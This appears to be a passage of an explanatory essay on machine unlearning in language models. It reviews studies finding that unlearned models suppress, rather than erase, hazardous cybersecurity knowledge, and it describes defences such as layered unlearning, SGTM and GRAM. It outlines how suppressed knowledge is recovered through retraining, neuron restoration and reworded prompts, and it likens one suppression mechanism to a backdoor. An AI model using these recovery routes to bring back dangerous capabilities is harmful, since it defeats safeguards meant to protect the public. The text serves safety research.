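The figure is a ratio of two accuracies, so part of it may come from guessing. If a model answered 80% of four-option questions correctly before unlearning, a recovery of 88% would bring it back to 70.4%. A model that only guessed would score 25%, which is already 31% of the original accuracy. If we count only accuracy above chance, the recovery would be 83%, so guessing doesn't change the conclusion much.

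The test works only if the retraining facts don't help the model answer the test questions. Suppose the retraining set stated that an author was born in 1950 and a test question asked how old the author was in 2000. A model with no earlier knowledge of the author could then pass, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had kept the old knowledge. Guo and colleagues' retraining test had this weakness when the model had to forget every athlete in one sport.

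In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Deeb and Roger dealt with this in several ways. In one of their four datasets, the retraining facts and the test facts came from different subjects. For WMDP, they dropped questions that tested skills or repeated a fact tested elsewhere. Another dataset paired randomly generated names with random birth years, so one person's year carries no information about anyone else's. The models first had to learn those birth years through fine-tuning, while the other three datasets tested what they already knew.

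Since the retraining could not have taught the test facts, the models must still have contained them. The unrelated facts most likely came back together because a single change had been suppressing them all. For example, a model trained on wrong answers could lower its loss by learning to work out the right answer and then choose another. Retraining on a few right answers would be enough to undo that one behavior for every question.

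This fits Jain and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact underneath. They found that further fine-tuning on a related task could revive a hidden ability with few examples. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, quotes their conclusion.

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning methods from 2024 without examining the models' internals. Their result shows that the knowledge survived, but it reveals little about what was suppressing it.

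### Inside 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic Fellows Program, 23 November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked for the suppression itself in 23 publicly released models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

They analyze individual neurons, which are single units in the feedforward part of a layer. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. If a neuron's vector were $(2, -1)$, an activation of 3 would add $(6, -3)$. Comparing each neuron before and after unlearning therefore shows which of these additions changed.

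They first scored the models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP in two ways. The usual way compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D, while the other compares those it gives to the text of the four answers. After unlearning, a model might give every letter a probability of 0.25 but still give the right answer's text a probability of 0.0008 and each wrong answer's text 0.0002 or less. The usual score would then be at chance, even though the model still ranks the right answer's text first.

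In 14 of the 23 models, the text of the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% on the usual test, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

A majority is not quite proof that any single model kept the knowledge, because a model without it would also rank some right answers first. That rate could be well above 25%, since the questions the original model got right probably include many of the easy ones. The experiments on the neurons give stronger evidence and also show that the methods suppress answers in two different ways.

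| | Switch set off by cybersecurity text | Suppression near the output |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Those that did best on the usual test | Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, TAR |
| Neurons that changed most | 20 to 100 times as active on cybersecurity text, still weak on other text | Active on all text before unlearning, then 3 to 50 times as active (hundreds of times for TAR) |
| Effect on the answer | Disrupts the computation that would produce it | Pushes it down after the middle layers seem to have computed it |
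| Damage to other text | Little | Considerable |

The switch resembles the unintended backdoor that Dang and colleagues described in RMU. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes the extra activity as noise that ruins the calculation but leaves the knowledge in place. RMU's junk vector would have the same effect.

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO compute their losses from output probabilities, which late layers affect more directly than early ones. This probably explains why their suppression occurs near the output, as in the last column of the "fiction" example. The neurons they amplify were already active on every kind of text, so amplifying them disrupts the model's processing of all text. TAR is more surprising in this group because it trains models specifically to withstand retraining.

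### Undoing a small part of the change

In several of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, so they changed roughly one in 10,000. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on which neurons they restored.

They also found that unlearning moved the hidden states for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. For two of the methods, cancelling only the movement in that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

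Feng and colleagues' objection is weak against this result. A single direction used for every question can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must have come from the rest of the model.

The result also suggests that some of the nine models in which the right answer did not rank first on most questions may have been suppressing most of the answers too. A model at 47% would fall just short of a majority, and a strong enough switch disrupts the probabilities of the answer texts as well as those of the letters. The count of 14 is therefore better read as the minimum number of models that suppress answers than as a division between failures and successes. It also counts released models rather than methods, so a method with several released versions could appear more than once.

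Removing a fact properly seems to require changing more of the model. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), traces how models recall facts. For 15 of 18 facts, removing the right answer required altering between 44 and 273 neurons. Altering the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* made the model name Borges instead of García Márquez. A model that had lost the fact but kept the general subject might well make the same guess.

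If one fact can depend on more than a hundred neurons, a change that a few dozen neurons can largely reverse is unlikely to have removed a whole field of knowledge. The comparison is loose because the facts in the companion post were not about hacking.

The companion post also shows why clean removal is hard. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely both for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to protect passwords would also make the model a little worse at questions about the Bible.

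### Why the usual test rewards a switch

The methods that scored best on WMDP trained the model to suppress what it knows about a topic instead of deleting it, and the design of the test makes this likely. The forget set contains none of the test questions, so a method that deleted only the facts in its documents would leave the model able to answer most questions about other facts, and would score poorly on forgetting.

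To score well on WMDP, an unlearning method has to affect facts outside its training sample. The easiest way to do that is to train the model to recognise the subject and disrupt whatever follows. Such a switch leaves other text alone, so MMLU accuracy stays high. A developer who selects methods by low WMDP accuracy and high MMLU accuracy is therefore likely to choose one that works this way.

According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly erased the information might do badly on today's tests. They also doubt that a trained model can completely lose cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the forget set, and they suggest separating such knowledge during training instead.

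Their study does not measure danger directly, since they did not test whether any of the 23 models could help with an attack. They also used only public models, so the results don't cover Anthropic's own commercial systems.

### When suppression may be enough

Suppression is less of a problem when users cannot alter the model. Most of the evidence above comes from people who could retrain a model or edit its hidden states. A user who only sends prompts to a company's server can do neither, so suppressing the knowledge may be enough if no prompt can bring it out.

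That last condition is hard to meet. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of six unlearning methods, used reworded questions and strategic prompts on models that had passed standard tests. These recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). This is the maximum, so the typical rate was lower, but a developer who relies on suppression has to plan for the worst case.

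Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, and the developer cannot take it back, so suppression can at best delay recovery of the suppressed knowledge. Keeping the weights private doesn't always prevent retraining either, because some companies let customers fine-tune their models.

Someone who asks for their personal data to be erased could reasonably object if it is only suppressed. Even if no user can extract the data, the developer still holds it in the weights, and may later release those weights or train a new model from them.

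### Making relearning slower

Some newer methods try to make suppressed knowledge harder to recover. For example, models treated with both RMU and EMBER's edits to the input embeddings had lower accuracy after retraining than models treated with RMU alone.

Minor-component unlearning works on directions in which hidden states vary little. A linear model shows why this could help. When someone retrains such a model on data whose features vary independently, each step multiplies the remaining error in a weight by

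$$1 - \eta v,$$

where $v$ is the variance of the feature that the weight acts on. Suppose the main direction has a variance of 100, a minor one has a variance of 1, and the learning rate is 0.005. Each step then leaves 50% of the error along the main direction and 99.5% along the minor one. After ten steps, retraining has repaired 99.9% of the damage along the main direction but only 5% along the minor one.

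Ordinary unlearning probably acts mostly along the main directions, where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output. Retraining can reverse that change just as easily. In the example, the minor direction needs a weight change ten times as large to move the output by the same typical amount, but an attacker could still undo more than 99% of it with 1,000 steps of retraining. Sondej and Yang's CIR also keeps its updates away from the main directions, and its forgetting survived retraining far better than GradDiff's.

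Layered unlearning is meant to defend against attackers who have only some of the forgotten facts, as in Deeb and Roger's test. The developer splits the forget set into groups and adds them one at a time. With three groups, the stages are as follows.

| Stage | Groups to forget | Groups to keep for now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C |
| 2 | A, B | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | None |

In stage 1, the model has to suppress A while B and C remain available, so it can't suppress all three with a single mechanism. Stages 2 and 3 then add separate suppression for B and C. An attacker who retrains the model on C may undo the suppression added in stage 3, but A and B should stay suppressed.

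The protection should be weaker against an attacker who retrains on A. All three stages suppress A, so this retraining could undo all of them and bring back B and C as well. The developer would have to guess which facts an attacker is likely to have and put those in the last group. More groups also mean more stages of training.

Layered unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights and is meant to prevent relearning one fact from restoring the rest. This may be enough if relearning the material takes as much data and computing power as learning it from scratch, because an attacker with those resources gains nothing from the unlearned model.

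### Isolating knowledge during pretraining

A developer can avoid the problem by controlling where the knowledge goes during training. The simplest way is to filter dangerous text out of the pretraining data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to suppress. *Deep Ignorance* presents this filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering. But the filter will miss some dangerous text and discard some harmless text, and a developer who also wants to give vetted researchers a model with the knowledge has to train a second one.

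Selective gradient masking (SGTM) keeps the dangerous text but confines what the model learns from it. Anthropic published the work in December 2025 as *Beyond Data Filtering*. The developer sets aside some weights as removable before pretraining begins. On text labelled as dangerous, the remaining weights follow

$$w_{\text{shared}} \leftarrow w_{\text{shared}} - \eta\, m\, \nabla L(w_{\text{shared}}),$$

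with $m = 0$, so they do not change and only the removable weights learn. On other text, $m = 1$. After training, the developer deletes the removable weights. LACUNA used a similar restriction to plant facts in known places.

Undoing SGTM's removal took seven times as many training steps as undoing RMU's. Anthropic (2025) also reports that SGTM removed dangerous knowledge with less harm to general abilities than filtering did, especially when some labels were wrong. This is probably because the removable weights specialise in the dangerous subject, so they also absorb part of what the model learns from unlabelled dangerous text. Under filtering, such text trains the whole model.

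*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM (Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules), gives each dangerous subject its own module, which the developer can switch on or off. One training run can then serve both the public, with the modules off, and trusted users, with the modules they need switched on.

In the GRAM experiments, deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering the data out before training. Anthropic reports that general performance did not suffer, and that restoring the deleted knowledge with a small amount of malicious data was about as hard as it was after filtering. An unlearning method applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning restored it. GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters,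 and the difference between having a module on and off grew with size. These are still small models, and Anthropic does not yet use the method in its products.

Resistance equal to filtering's is about the most any method can offer, because any capable model will learn the subject from enough dangerous text. But the developer must decide what to isolate, and label the text, before pretraining. That is feasible for a few broad subjects such as virology or hacking. The method can't be applied to models that already exist, and it can't handle a person who asks for erasure a year after training, since no developer could have set aside a module for everyone who might ask.
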